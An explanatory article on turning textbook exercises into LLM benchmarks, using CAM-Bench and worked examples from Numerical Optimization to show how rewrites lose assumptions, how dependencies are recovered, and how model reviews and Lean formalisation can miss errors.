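# Building LLM benchmarks from textbook exercises: review, constrained repair and re-review

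## Why textbook exercises have to be rewritten, and what it means to stay faithful

A benchmark for a large language model (LLM) is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the model every question and publish the share it got right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

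Strictly, a benchmark score describes only the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this accuracy from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which people who quote a score often have in mind. Inferring the wider accuracy from the score goes wrong if the questions don't match the benchmark's description. For example, if some exercises in an optimization benchmark have become easier or false, the benchmark still produces a score, and the score alone doesn't show that the exercises have changed.

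An item is a question together with its grading material, which may be a number, the letter of the right option, or a program that checks the answer. Writing good items from scratch is slow, and many benchmarks reuse existing material. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources.

Textbooks are an obvious source of benchmark problems because someone who knows the subject has already chosen the exercises and put them in order. The chapters also map the field. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) turned that map into a list of competencies with only a few hours of an expert's time. Some exercises come with answers, and *StudyBench* (2026), which measures how much models can teach themselves from textbooks, takes its reference answers from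 the books or their official solution manuals. One known drawback, which Bean and colleagues raise about reused material in general, is that a model may have seen the problems in training. Another is more specific to textbooks, and one short exercise can show it.

### An exercise that cannot be posed alone

Exercise 7.2 in the textbook *Numerical Optimization* reads, in full:

> Show that the matrix $\hat H_{k+1}$ in (7.21) is singular.

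A student turns back a few pages. Formula (7.21) belongs to a passage on methods that search for the minimum of a function step by step. There $s_k$ is the latest step, $y_k$ is the change in the function's gradient over that step, and the matrix is

$$\hat H_{k+1} = I - \frac{s_k y_k^T}{y_k^T s_k}.$$

The exercise takes one line when the formula is given. Multiplying the matrix by $s_k$ gives $s_k - s_k = 0$, and $s_k$ is nonzero because otherwise the denominator would be zero. The matrix therefore sends a nonzero vector to zero, so it is singular. A model that sees only the printed sentence, without the formula, has to guess which matrix is meant or remember it from the book, and if it remembers, the item measures memory.

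*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the exercise so that it can stand alone. The new version writes out the formula, declares $s_k$ and $y_k$ to be vectors in $\mathbb{R}^n$, and requires $y_k^T s_k \neq 0$. That last condition is not in the printed sentence, but the formula implies it because the fraction is undefined without it.

The printed sentence is the *source exercise*. Formula (7.21) is a *dependency*, an item elsewhere in the book (a definition, formula, theorem, algorithm or convention) that the exercise relies on. *Enrichment* adds the dependencies and the unstated conditions to the exercise. The result is the *target statement*, which is self-contained and still in ordinary mathematical language.

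Exercises often lack more than a single formula. *TaoBench* (2026), another benchmark adapted from textbook exercises, reports that an exercise typically depends on earlier theorems, definitions and notation, often from several subsections. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), a translation of a logic textbook into the proof language Lean, one lemma depends directly or indirectly on 79 Lean declarations from 11 items in the book.

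### Adapting an exercise or writing a new one

Some builders avoid the problem by not using the exercises. Islam and colleagues have a model write new multiple-choice questions from the chapter text. They remove the end-of-chapter exercises first, so that the model doesn't reproduce existing problems or bias the benchmark towards the textbook's style of question. The new questions still have to be correct, grounded in the chapter and answerable without it. But they don't have to match an earlier question, so an edit that changes a condition and the answer just produces a different question, which may be better.

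Somebody who adapts an exercise does not have that freedom. If they change a condition in Exercise 7.2, the result may be a good problem, but it is no longer Exercise 7.2, and a score on it no longer shows how well a model does on the book's exercises. Faithfulness to a source task is therefore mainly a concern for people who adapt existing tasks.

### What a faithful rewrite keeps

A target statement is *faithful* when it keeps the following from its source:

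- the assumptions, including those that the exercise inherits from its chapter;
- the domains, that is, what kind of object each letter stands for;
- the quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") and their order;
- the direction of implication, since "if A then B" and "if B then A" are different claims and "if and only if" needs both;
- the task, such as proving a claim or computing a value;
- the conclusion, neither weaker nor stronger.

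Wording and notation can change freely. Long and colleagues allow a reformulation if it is equivalent to the original and has the same domain, quantifiers and conclusion.

This is harder to apply strictly than it sounds, as Exercise 7.2 shows. In the book, $s_k$ and $y_k$ are a step and a change in gradient, but in the target statement they are any two vectors with $y_k^T s_k \neq 0$, so the rewritten claim is slightly more general. The model that reviewed the rewrite accepted it, which seems right, because the one-line proof doesn't depend on where the vectors came from. But Long and colleagues count a strengthened conclusion as a defect, just as they do a weakened one, so a person or a model has to judge when extra generality is harmless.

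It is easy to confuse faithfulness with three other properties. A statement is *self-contained* if a reader without the book can tell exactly what it asks. It is *true* if the claim holds. It is *gradable* if a program can settle whether an answer is right. An invented example pulls them apart. Suppose a chapter opens with the convention that all letters stand for positive real numbers, and its first exercise is "Show that $x^2 < y^2$ implies $x < y$." A good target statement would be "Let $x$ and $y$ be positive real numbers. Show that $x^2 < y^2$ implies $x < y$", which has all four properties. Small changes remove them:

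| Target statement | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| With $x$ and $y$ as in the chapter's convention, show that $x^2 < y^2$ implies $x < y$. | faithful, true | self-contained: the convention is still in the book |
| Let $x$ and $y$ be real numbers. Show that $x^2 < y^2$ implies $x < y$. | self-contained, gradable | true (try $x = 1$, $y = -2$) and faithful |
| Let $x$ and $y$ be positive real numbers. Show that $x < y$ implies $x^2 < y^2$. | self-contained, true, gradable | faithful: the implication runs the other way |

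A rewrite can also be faithful to the book and still be false. If the printer had set "nonzero" instead of "positive" in the convention, the exercise would be wrong in the book, and a faithful target statement would repeat the mistake. A builder might well want to correct it, but that is an editorial decision about the book, and the builder should record it.

Real exercises fail in the same ways. Exercise 14.8 of *Numerical Optimization* asks for a proof that a block matrix is nonsingular if and only if one of its blocks, $A$, has full row rank. The first rewrite omitted the chapter's assumption that two other blocks are diagonal matrices with positive diagonal entries. If both of those blocks are zero, the block matrix is singular whatever $A$ is, so the rewritten claim is false.

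Exercise 18.5, which requires writing out a linearized constraint at four given points, failed for a different reason. The reviewing model rated the rewrite faithful and self-contained but rejected it because CAM-Bench grades proofs and the exercise has no theorem to prove. A benchmark with an answer key could probably have used it. Unlike the other three properties, gradability therefore depends on the grader.

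The reversed implication is arguably the worst of these failures for a benchmark. A false statement can be refuted with a counterexample, and an item that no model ever solves looks suspicious. But the reversed version is true and provable, so a model can get credit for proving something the textbook exercise didn't ask for.

### Names for the defects and the decisions

A reviewer who compares a target statement with its source needs a short vocabulary. Long and colleagues use four names for defects, given here with "unresolved definition" for what they label a missing one:

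- A *missing assumption* is a condition that the source states or inherits and that the target statement lacks or alters.
- *Task drift* is a change that makes the target statement ask for something not equivalent to the source task.
- A *missing dependency* is material from elsewhere in the book that the target statement still needs and does not restate.
- An *unresolved definition* is a term, symbol or function without a definition precise enough to fix its meaning.

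The review ends in one of three decisions:

- *Accept* means use the statement.
- *Revise* means repair a local defect.
- *Hold* means keep the statement out for now.

Exercise 14.8 was marked "revise" because it had lost its positivity condition, which counts as a missing assumption. Exercise 18.5 had none of the four defects and was marked "hold" only because of its form.

### Lean, and what compiling does not show

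Most benchmarks grade answers by comparing them with a key. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part. This doesn't work for "show that" exercises, because a correct proof can take many forms. One alternative is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person or a model writes a statement and then a proof, and Lean rejects the file if a step does not follow.

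The statement can come before the proof. Lean has a placeholder, the word `sorry`, which the manual of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, describes as a temporary stand-in for an unfinished proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning. According to the official reference for Lean, the placeholder works through a special axiom that has no place in finished proofs. The invented exercise looks like this:

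```
theorem exercise_1 (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (h : x ^ 2 < y ^ 2) : x < y := by
  sorry
```

The first line declares two real numbers and assumes both are positive. The second assumes $x^2 < y^2$ and states the conclusion, $x < y$. In a benchmark, the model receives this text, called the *formal target*, and has to replace `sorry` with a proof.

If we delete `(hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)`, the file still compiles, but the statement is false. If we delete only the condition on $x$, the file also compiles, and the statement is still true because a positive $y$ is enough, but it claims a little more than the book does. Compiling shows only that the statement is well formed, not that it matches the book's, because the compiler has no access to the book. Once the statement is fixed, Lean checks the proof rigorously, so nearly all the risk in such an item is in the few lines before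 `sorry`.

### CAM-Bench

This risk is unusually easy to study in CAM-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026. Long and colleagues built it because existing formal benchmarks concentrate on olympiad-style problems and algebra. Its 778 exercises come from graduate textbooks and course problem sets in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. They produce 1,000 Lean proof targets, since an exercise that makes two claims can become two theorems. Each entry in the public repository holds the Lean statement, a version in ordinary language, topic tags, and the book, chapter and exercise number. In the main evaluation, a model gets credit for an exercise only if it fills every `sorry` in the file, so one false target makes it impossible to get credit for the whole exercise.

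A model first removes hints and background narrative from the printed exercise. The pipeline then looks up the exercise's dependencies, and a model incorporates them into a target statement. A reviewing model compares that statement with the source exercise and decides whether to accept, revise or hold it. A *constrained repair* may change only the target statement, and only to fix defects that the review named. Every repaired statement goes back for *re-review* against the source. Approved statements go to Lean in blocks, with separate blocks for definitions, optimization problems and theorems. Lean compiles each block, and a further review compares the block's meaning with the approved text.

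For each problem, Long and colleagues release the raw exercise, the recovered context, the target statement and the Lean version, so anyone who doubts an item can compare all four.

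## Recovering missing context from the book and recording where it came from

In CAM-Bench, a model rewrites each exercise several times between the printed sentence and the target statement, and any of those rewrites can go wrong. Long and colleagues therefore store five versions of the text, each under its own field name:

| Stored version | What it holds | What a comparison with the previous version can expose |
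|---|---|---|
| `problem` | the exercise as it came out of the textbook | nothing, since there is no earlier version |
| `problem_clean` | the task without hints, background or plotting instructions | a condition or part of the task that went out with the padding |
| `problem_with_context` | the cleaned task plus its dependencies, with their labels | a dependency that is absent, incomplete or from the wrong place |
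| `problem_standardized_math` | the same material as one problem, in uniform notation | a change of meaning during the tidying |
| `problem_finally` | the target statement, with definitions and implicit conditions written out | a missing assumption, or an addition that nothing supports |

Reviewers can catch a mistake in `problem` itself only by checking it against the book. If the extraction software turns a ≤ sign into <, every later version can contain the same error.

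The stored versions help to locate the source of a fault, such as the missing positivity condition in Exercise 14.8. Someone with the full record can see whether the search never found that condition or a later rewrite dropped it, and so whether to improve the search or make the rewriting stricter.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a reason for caution about having a model make these comparisons. It tests whether models can identify what someone has removed from a text, and they did worse when less was missing, especially in poems and sequences of numbers. An exercise missing only one hypothesis is therefore the harder case. For the cleaning step, which mostly deletes text, an ordinary file-comparison program will list every change, so a person or a model only has to judge whether the changes matter.

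It is less clear how much of the record outsiders can get. The paper describes a fuller release, but Long and colleagues do not mention the five versions in the public repository's README.

### Cleaning the printed exercise

Cleaning can be a very small edit. In Exercise 11.5, it removes only the final hint to use the singular-value decomposition. It removes much more from Exercise 17.3, which opens with an account of chemical reactions in a cell. The cleaned version keeps only the matrix, the constraints, the task of finding the highest growth rate, and a reference to a data file, `fba_data.m`. A search of the book's text may not supply that file.

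Long and colleagues give the model conflicting instructions for this step. It must preserve the mathematical meaning exactly, along with every formula and reference number, but it must also "delete aggressively", treat deletion as the default, and never return the text unchanged.

A model can follow all of these instructions when an exercise comes with a long story. But Exercise 7.2 is a single short sentence with nothing to cut, so the ban on unchanged text requires an edit that can't improve it and might harm it. The model broke the ban at least once, when its cleaned version of Exercise 16.24 matched the book word for word. That was the right result, but it shouldn't depend on a model disobeying its instructions.

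Deleting by default can also remove part of the task. Long and colleagues list plots, figures and most comparisons with a baseline method for deletion because they regard these as presentation. This is reasonable for a benchmark of Lean proofs, since producing a graph is not a proof task, but a builder with a different grader would lose real questions. A safer prompt would let the model return the text unchanged, and a program could then check that every formula and reference number is still there.

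### Following the references

The next step recovers the dependencies. The search is recursive, which means that it runs again on whatever it finds:

1. Extract the references from the exercise, such as "(7.21)" or "Algorithm 16.4".
2. Look up each one in the corpus, the collection of items from the textbooks.
3. Extract the references in each item found and look those up too, down to a fixed number of levels.
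4. Skip any reference that is already on the path from the exercise to the current item.
5. Merge from the bottom up. A model works the text of each item into the item that cites it, until everything is part of the exercise.
6. Make implicit conditions explicit, such as a denominator that must not be zero.

Each item records its label, source text and distance from the exercise, so a reader can trace an insertion back to the book.

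Step 4 prevents loops. Without it, if a theorem and a lemma cite each other, the search would go back and forth between them until it reached the limit. The check covers only the current path, so a definition that two branches cite can be included twice. The model is supposed to remove the duplicate when it merges the text.

The merging order also matters, because each piece should be complete before another relies on it. If an exercise cites an algorithm that cites a formula, the formula goes into the algorithm before the algorithm goes into the exercise.

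When a lookup finds nothing, the published algorithm moves on to the next reference without recording the failure. Long and colleagues' rule for such cases is to exclude the exercise rather than let a model guess the missing material, but the rule works only if a later check detects the gap.

Unnumbered conventions are even harder to recover, because there is no reference to extract. Exercise 14.8 may have lost its positivity condition this way. The exercise cites the matrix by number, (14.16), but the condition belongs to the chapter's general setting. Long and colleagues say that `problem_with_context` can include surrounding assumptions, but the algorithm they give has no step for finding unlabelled ones.

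### Exercise 16.24

Exercise 16.24 of *Numerical Optimization* begins "Program Algorithm 16.4 and use it to solve problem (16.76)", and then sets every starting value to 1. One of its two references leads to a third item:

```
Exercise 16.24
├── problem (16.76)
└── Algorithm 16.4
    └── formula (16.58)
```

Problem (16.76) is a small quadratic program, which means a quadratic function to optimize under linear constraints:

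$$\max\; 6x_1 + 4x_2 - 13 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 \le 3,\; x_1 \ge 0,\; x_2 \ge 0.$$

Algorithm 16.4 approaches the solution of such a problem step by step. Besides $x$, it keeps two lists of $m$ positive numbers, $y$ and $\lambda$, with one entry in each for every constraint. Their average product, $\mu = y^T\lambda/m$, should shrink towards zero. At each step the algorithm first solves the linear system (16.58) for a trial move and works out the value $\mu_{\text{aff}}$ that $\mu$ would have after it. It then sets

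$$\sigma = \left(\frac{\mu_{\text{aff}}}{\mu}\right)^3.$$

If the trial move would cut $\mu$ to a tenth of its current value, $\sigma$ is 0.001, and the real move can head almost straight for the solution. If $\sigma$ is near 1, the real move should be more cautious.

In `problem_with_context`, the two formulas and the algorithm appear under their labels, so a reader can see where each came from. The standardized version removes the labels and presents everything as one problem. It also changes "Program Algorithm 16.4 and use it" to an instruction to use the algorithm, omitting the request to write a program.

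The recovered algorithm has a larger gap when compared with the book. The version that Long and colleagues print stops once $\sigma$ has a value, but the book has three more lines, which solve another system, (16.67), for the actual move, choose a step length using (16.66), and go to the next point. Without those lines, the algorithm never uses $\sigma$ or leaves the starting point. Long and colleagues may have shortened the algorithm for print, although their standardized version stops at the same place and they name only (16.58) as a further formula that the algorithm needs. If the stored algorithm was incomplete, a deeper search wouldn't have helped, because the references to (16.66) and (16.67) are in the missing lines.

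The symbols have gaps too. The printed context version uses two vectors, $r_d$ and $r_p$, without defining them. The standardized version does define them, and correctly, since the book has the same formulas directly below (16.58). But the printed record doesn't show where the definitions came from. $G$, $A$, $b$ and $c$ have no definition in either version. In the book they belong to the general form of the problem at the start of the section,

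$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 x^T G x + x^T c \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b,$$

and Algorithm 16.4 does not cite that formula. A solver has to turn the maximum into a minimum and then read off $G = 2I$, $c = (-6, -4)^T$ and so on. The prompt for the target statement does tell the model to check that every symbol has a definition, so a later step could still have filled this gap.

The missing lines might never affect a score, because the problem is small enough to solve by hand, with solution $x = (2, 1)$. A model graded against an answer key could get full marks without running the algorithm, even though running it is most of what the exercise asks for.

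### How deep the search should go

Long and colleagues do not report their depth limit. Their prompt for the target statement has instructions for third-level references and beyond, so the limit was probably at least three.

With a limit of one, Exercise 16.24 would get Algorithm 16.4 but not (16.58), the system the algorithm has to solve at every step. A reviewer who noticed the omission would put the exercise on hold. Reviewers put 351 of 1,550 exercises on hold for a missing dependency in the first review, though a shallow limit is only one possible cause.

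If the reviewer doesn't notice that an exercise is missing context, the tested model may answer it anyway. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) took self-contained puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and deleted structurally important examples, and frontier models still rarely declined to answer. Textbook exercises may differ, but a builder can't rely on refusals to reveal the incomplete ones. The answers might not reveal them either, since a wrong answer would look like any other and the model might answer correctly because it had memorized the book.

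A deep search can add too much context. If every item cites three others, the search brings in 12 items at a depth limit of two, 39 at three and 120 at four. Most exercises won't branch that fast, but even a dozen inserted items make a target statement hard to read and review.

Depth also means more rewriting. The model rewrites each item before merging it into the one above, so a formula three levels down has gone through four rewrites by the time it is part of the exercise. If each rewrite had, for example, an independent 98% chance of leaving the formula intact, the chance of it staying intact through all four would be about 92%.

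A fixed limit is crude because distance is a poor guide to importance. Formula (16.58) is two levels away, but the algorithm is useless without it. A better rule would be to stop when every remaining term is either defined in the statement or standard enough for any reader in the field to know. That is harder to automate, since somebody has to decide what counts as standard.

### What the model may add

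Once the model has the dependencies, it can write out conditions that the exercise leaves implicit. Long and colleagues allow a condition if the source exercise or a recovered dependency supports it, or if an object already in the statement needs it to be well formed.

A reviewer can check context taken from the exercise or the book against its source passage, but context added for well-formedness has no such passage. Well-formedness could therefore become an excuse for adding whatever makes a claim true. In Exercise 7.2, it is used as intended, to rule out a zero denominator.

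Exercise 11.5 is a better test. Provided that $J^T r$ is not zero, the following function is supposed to fall steadily as $\lambda$ grows, and the task is to prove it:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \lVert (J^T J + \lambda I)^{-1} J^T r \rVert.$$

The printed sentence gives no range for $\lambda$. In the simplest case $J$ and $r$ are both the number 1, and the formula becomes

$$\phi(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|1 + \lambda|}.$$

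$\phi(\lambda)$ is defined for every $\lambda$ except $-1$, but it isn't decreasing everywhere, since $\phi(-3)$ is 0.5 and $\phi(-2)$ is 1. The claim is true for $\lambda > -1$.

Well-formedness therefore justifies only the condition $\lambda \neq -1$, and the claim is still false under that condition. Adding $\lambda > 0$ would make it true, and this is very likely the intended condition, because $\lambda$ is normally nonnegative in the methods that use this formula. The model would be right to add such a restriction, but the support has to come from the chapter, so the exercise should wait until the search has recovered the relevant passage.

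This suggests a strict reading of the rule, in which a condition is needed for well-formedness only if some expression in the statement has no meaning without it. Conditions requiring nonzero denominators, invertible matrices or matching dimensions usually meet this test. Long and colleagues also say the model may make convexity explicit, but a function has values whether or not it is convex, so a convexity condition will nearly always need support from the book. The positivity condition in Exercise 14.8 also fails the strict test, since the block matrix exists whatever is on the diagonals. Restoring that condition was legitimate because the chapter assumes it.

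### How a supplied definition can break a claim

The prompt for the target statement is looser about definitions than about conditions. The model may add only conditions that the input directly supports. For definitions, the only instruction is to add any that are missing and make them precise. The prompt does not explicitly include the paper's general rule that inserted definitions must also be traceable.

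Exercise 8.14 shows why it should. It concerns a polyhedron in $n$ dimensions, $C = \{x \mid Ax \le b\}$, with at least one point that satisfies all the inequalities strictly. The task is to show that the largest ellipsoid inside $C$, enlarged by a factor of $n$ about its centre, contains $C$. In the plane, doubling the largest ellipse inside a polygon covers the polygon.

The target statement adds the dimensions of $A$ and $b$, a definition of an ellipsoid and a formula for the enlargement. The two earlier versions that Long and colleagues print do not define an ellipsoid. The textbook defines one in Chapter 2, but the exercise does not refer to that passage, so a search has no reference to follow.

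The exercise does not require $C$ to be bounded, so a largest ellipsoid may not exist. A half-plane, for example, is an unbounded polyhedron with room for ellipses of any size. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Geometric problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the ellipsoid results for convex sets that are bounded and have a nonempty interior. For such sets, "the largest ellipsoid" is well defined. Ball, in *Ellipsoids of maximal volume in convex bodies*, credits Fritz John with the 1948 proof that every convex body contains exactly one ellipsoid of maximal volume.

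A model could have added the assumption that $C$ is bounded, on the ground that "the largest ellipsoid" has no meaning without it. The target statement instead says that if $E$ is a maximum-volume ellipsoid contained in $C$, then the enlarged $E$ contains $C$. When $C$ is unbounded, no such $E$ exists and the claim holds trivially. The conditional seems the better choice because it adds no assumption.

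The definition carries more risk. The textbook defines an ellipsoid with centre $c$ as

$$E = \{x \mid (x - c)^T P^{-1} (x - c) \le 1\},$$

where $P$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix that fixes the shape. The ≤ sign makes the ellipsoid closed, which means that it includes its surface. Now suppose, as an invented variant, that a model writes < instead. The ellipsoid is then open: it has the same centre, shape and volume but no surface.

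In one dimension ($n = 1$), an ellipsoid is an interval. If ellipsoids are closed, the largest one inside $C = [-1, 1]$ is $C$ itself. Enlarging it by a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, so it contains $C$ and the exercise's claim holds. If ellipsoids are open, the largest one is $(-1, 1)$, which leaves out the two endpoints of $C$. Enlarging it by a factor of 1 still leaves them out, so the claim is false.

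The same thing happens in higher dimensions. The largest ellipse inside an equilateral triangle is the inscribed circle, and doubling its radius gives the circle through the three corners. If the larger disc is open, it doesn't contain the corners.

The open version keeps the exercise's assumptions, quantifiers and conclusion, so a reviewer who checked only those would find nothing wrong. If the record named the passage in Chapter 2 as the source of the definition, the reviewer could compare the two formulas and see the changed sign.

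## Reviewing the rewritten exercise against the original

CAM-Bench gives this comparison to a model, which reviews each target statement before anyone translates it into Lean. Long and colleagues tell the reviewing model to ignore style and to compare `problem_finally`, the target statement, with `problem`, the exercise as it came out of the book. It has four questions to answer:

1. Does the target statement keep all the assumptions of the source exercise?
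2. Does it keep the task and the conclusion?
3. Is it self-contained?
4. Is it suitable for Lean?

The first question is hard to answer from `problem` alone, because it is often a single sentence and most of its assumptions are elsewhere in the chapter. The prompt covers assumptions that are only implicit in the source, but it does not tell the model to read the recovered context. The model's review of Exercise 14.8 took into account the chapter's assumption that the diagonal entries are positive, which the printed sentence doesn't mention. That assumption may have come from training, which wouldn't supply it for an obscure book. Giving the reviewer the recovered passages along with the printed sentence is safer.

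### What counts as a defect

| Defect | When to flag it |
|---|---|
| Missing assumption | The source requires something to be nonzero, positive, invertible, continuous, bounded, unique or within some range, and the target statement drops or alters the requirement. |
| Task drift | "There exists" has become "for every", an equivalence has lost one direction, a variable has a different domain, or the conclusion is weaker, stronger, absent or new. |
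| Missing dependency | The target statement relies on an equation, theorem, algorithm or earlier exercise without restating its content. |
| Unresolved definition | A specialized term, function or symbol has no precise meaning in the statement. |

A leftover reference number is harmless if the statement also includes the content it refers to, so the reviewer has to read the whole statement before flagging a missing dependency. A missing definition is a problem only if it makes the statement ambiguous or prevents its translation into Lean. One of the prompt's examples is "ill-conditioned", which textbooks use without a fixed threshold.

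The first two rows overlap. For example, a rewrite that changes "positive" to "real" both loses an assumption and changes a domain. The overlap does little harm because both flags lead to the same decision.

A more serious problem is that the prompt tells the reviewer to check for lost or changed assumptions and for dropped or added conclusions, but has no flag meant for *added* assumptions. Suppose a model had inserted "$C$ is bounded" into Exercise 8.14, about the largest ellipsoid in a polyhedron. A careful reviewer could flag this as task drift, because the claim now covers fewer cases, but a reviewer who followed the prompt's list might never look for it.

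### From flags to a decision

Long and colleagues define accept, revise and hold separately. Together, the definitions amount to going down this list and stopping at the first line that applies:

1. The review failed or its result is uncertain: hold.
2. The statement has a missing dependency: hold.
3. The task is unsuitable for Lean: hold.
4. The statement has a missing assumption, task drift or an unresolved definition: revise.
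5. Nothing is wrong: accept.

The order matters when an exercise has two defects. If it lacks both an assumption and a theorem, it goes on hold, because restoring the assumption would still leave it unusable. The first line differs from the others because an unreadable review provides no information about the exercise, so the obvious response is to run the review again.

A missing assumption leads to "revise" and a missing dependency to "hold" because the missing text is usually available only for the assumption. A reviewer who notices a missing assumption can usually write the condition down and point to the passage that supports it, so the repair is close to copying. When a dependency is missing, the pipeline doesn't have the text, and a model that tried to repair the statement would have to invent it.

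Exercise 7.3 shows how an invention could go wrong. The printed exercise is "Derive the formula (7.23) under the assumption that line searches are exact." An exact line search goes along a direction $p_k$ to the point where the function is lowest, so the new gradient, $g$, is perpendicular to $p_k$. The formula gives the next search direction:

$$-H_{k+1}\,g = -g + \frac{g^T y_k}{y_k^T p_k}\,p_k.$$

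The target statement includes the formula and the line-search condition, but it doesn't define the matrix $H_{k+1}$. If $H_{k+1}$ is the zero matrix, the left side is zero, but the right side is nonzero whenever $g$ is nonzero, because $g$ and $p_k$ are perpendicular and cannot cancel. The reviewing model put the exercise on hold because the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated assumptions.

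In the book, $H_{k+1}$ comes from applying a standard matrix update, called BFGS, to the identity matrix:

$$H_{k+1} = V^T V + \frac{s_k s_k^T}{y_k^T s_k}, \qquad V = I - \frac{y_k s_k^T}{y_k^T s_k}.$$

The step $s_k$ is a multiple of $p_k$, so $s_k^T g = 0$. Therefore $Vg = g$ and the last term contributes nothing, which leaves $H_{k+1}g = V^T g$. Changing the sign gives the formula.

Without this definition, there are at least two other matrices a model might plausibly use. One comes from the usual BFGS formula, which updates the previous matrix instead of the identity, so it has $V^T H_k V$ where the book has $V^T V$. The right side would then have to start with $-H_k g$, so the claim is false in general. Another is the matrix from the neighbouring Exercise 7.2, which equals $V^T$. It makes the formula true whether or not the line search is exact, so a solver would not need the one assumption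 that the exercise states.

Exercise 7.3 could also be labelled an unresolved definition, since $H_{k+1}$ is never defined. That label would have led to "revise". The reviewer should therefore check `problem_with_context` before choosing a label. If the update formula is there, a later rewrite dropped it and a repair can restore it. If not, the exercise has to be set aside until somebody finds the formula in the book.

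### Exercises that ask for an answer

The third line of the list sent Exercise 18.5 to "hold". The exercise gives the constraint $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$ and four points, and asks for the linearized constraint at each one. Linearizing replaces the curve with a straight-line approximation, in which $p$ is the step away from the point:

$$2x_1 p_1 + 2x_2 p_2 + (x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1) = 0.$$

At $(0, 1)$ this reduces to $p_2 = 0$. At $(0, 0)$ it becomes $-1 = 0$, which no step can satisfy.

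The reviewing model suggested turning the exercise into theorems that state the four results. This would suit Lean, but it would give away the answer. A solver would only have to confirm that the constraint at $(0, 0)$ is impossible, while the book's reader has to discover it.

*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to handle such tasks. In its Lean framework, the solver first constructs the answer and then proves it correct. For Exercise 18.5, a builder would still have to specify the form of the answer. Otherwise, a solver could substitute the point into the general formula and return the result without simplifying it.

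The prompt is also inconsistent about these exercises. It lists mathematically precise computational statements as suitable for Lean, but tells the reviewer to choose "hold" if the statement contains a verb such as "compute". "Compute the maximum of this function" meets both descriptions. An earlier prompt makes the conflict worse by forbidding the model that writes the target statement from restating the task in any form, so a "compute" exercise reaches the reviewer with its verb intact and the reviewer has to hold it. Unsuitable form was the most common reason for a hold in the first review.

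A better test would be whether the exercise has a definite answer that the grader can check, whatever verb it uses. Exercise 18.5 would pass, while a request to discuss the merits of a method would not.

### Boundary cases and counterexamples

Before accepting a statement, the reviewing model must test boundary cases, such as empty sets and zero values, and give a concrete counterexample if one fails. For Exercise 7.2 it tried $n = 1$. The matrix is then a single number,

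$$1 - \frac{s_k y_k}{y_k s_k} = 0,$$

which is singular, as the exercise claims. The model accepted the statement. It did not comment on some leftover material, a function $f$ and an equation for the next search direction, which the claim doesn't need. The leftovers are harmless here because the one-line proof works without them, but they are the kind of addition that the flags don't cover.

A counterexample is better evidence than an opinion because other people can check it without trusting the reviewer. If a reviewer writes that a statement seems to need another condition, someone has to work through the whole problem again to see whether it does. For Exercise 14.8, the model gave two zero matrices as a counterexample, which anyone can check by substitution.

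The counterexample shows that the target statement is false. To find where the mistake came from, the reviewer tries the same case on the source. If a condition in the source rules the case out, that condition is the missing assumption. In Exercise 14.8, it is the positivity condition, which excludes zero matrices. If the source also allows the case, the source itself is false and the rewrite has copied the mistake.

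Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a statement can be true at every boundary and false in between. A reversed implication can even be true everywhere, in which case no boundary check will reveal that the book asked for the converse.

### Exercise 7.7

Exercise 7.7 concerns a surface of minimum area over the unit square. As the review log gives it, the exercise divides each edge of the square into $q$ intervals, which makes $(q+1)^2$ grid points, and labels the points row by row. The height of the surface at point $j$ is $x_j$. The task is to approximate the area over each small square and show that the result has a form involving

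$$(x_j - x_{j+q+1})^2 \quad \text{and} \quad (x_{j+1} - x_{j+q})^2.$$

The target statement gives the corners of a small square as points $j$, $j+1$, $j+q$ and $j+q+1$. The reviewing model marked this as task drift, on the grounds that a row has $q+1$ points, so the point directly above $j$ would be $j+q+1$, not $j+q$. Its suggested correction was $j$, $j+1$, $j+q+1$ and $j+q+2$.

The model was right about the grid. The smallest case, $q = 1$, has one square and four points:

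```
3 --- 4
|     |
1 --- 2
```

The corners in the target statement would be 1, 2, 2 and 3, which is impossible. The suggested corners are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

But the same test also breaks the formula in the source. The formula ought to compare heights along the two diagonals of the square. To see why, take a flat sheet that rises with slope $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other. Over a square of side $1/q$ its area is

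$$\frac{1}{q^2}\sqrt{1 + a^2 + b^2}.$$

The height changes by $(a+b)/q$ along one diagonal and, apart from the sign, by $(a-b)/q$ along the other. The squares of these two changes add up to $2(a^2+b^2)/q^2$, which is all we need to find the area. The source formula compares different points:

| | Points compared | At $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the source | $j$ with $j+q+1$, and $j+1$ with $j+q$ | 1 with 3, and 2 with 2 |
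| Diagonals of the square | $j$ with $j+q+2$, and $j+1$ with $j+q+1$ | 1 with 4, and 2 with 3 |

At $q = 1$, the second difference in the source is $x_2 - x_2$, which is always zero. If the sheet has height 0 along the left edge and 1 along the right, its true area is $\sqrt{2}$, but both differences in the source formula are zero, so it gives an area of 1, as if the sheet were level.

The source formula appears to contain the same off-by-one error as the target statement, since it would be correct on a grid with $q$ points in a row instead of $q+1$. Both use the same four indices, so the rewriting model probably took the corners from the source formula.

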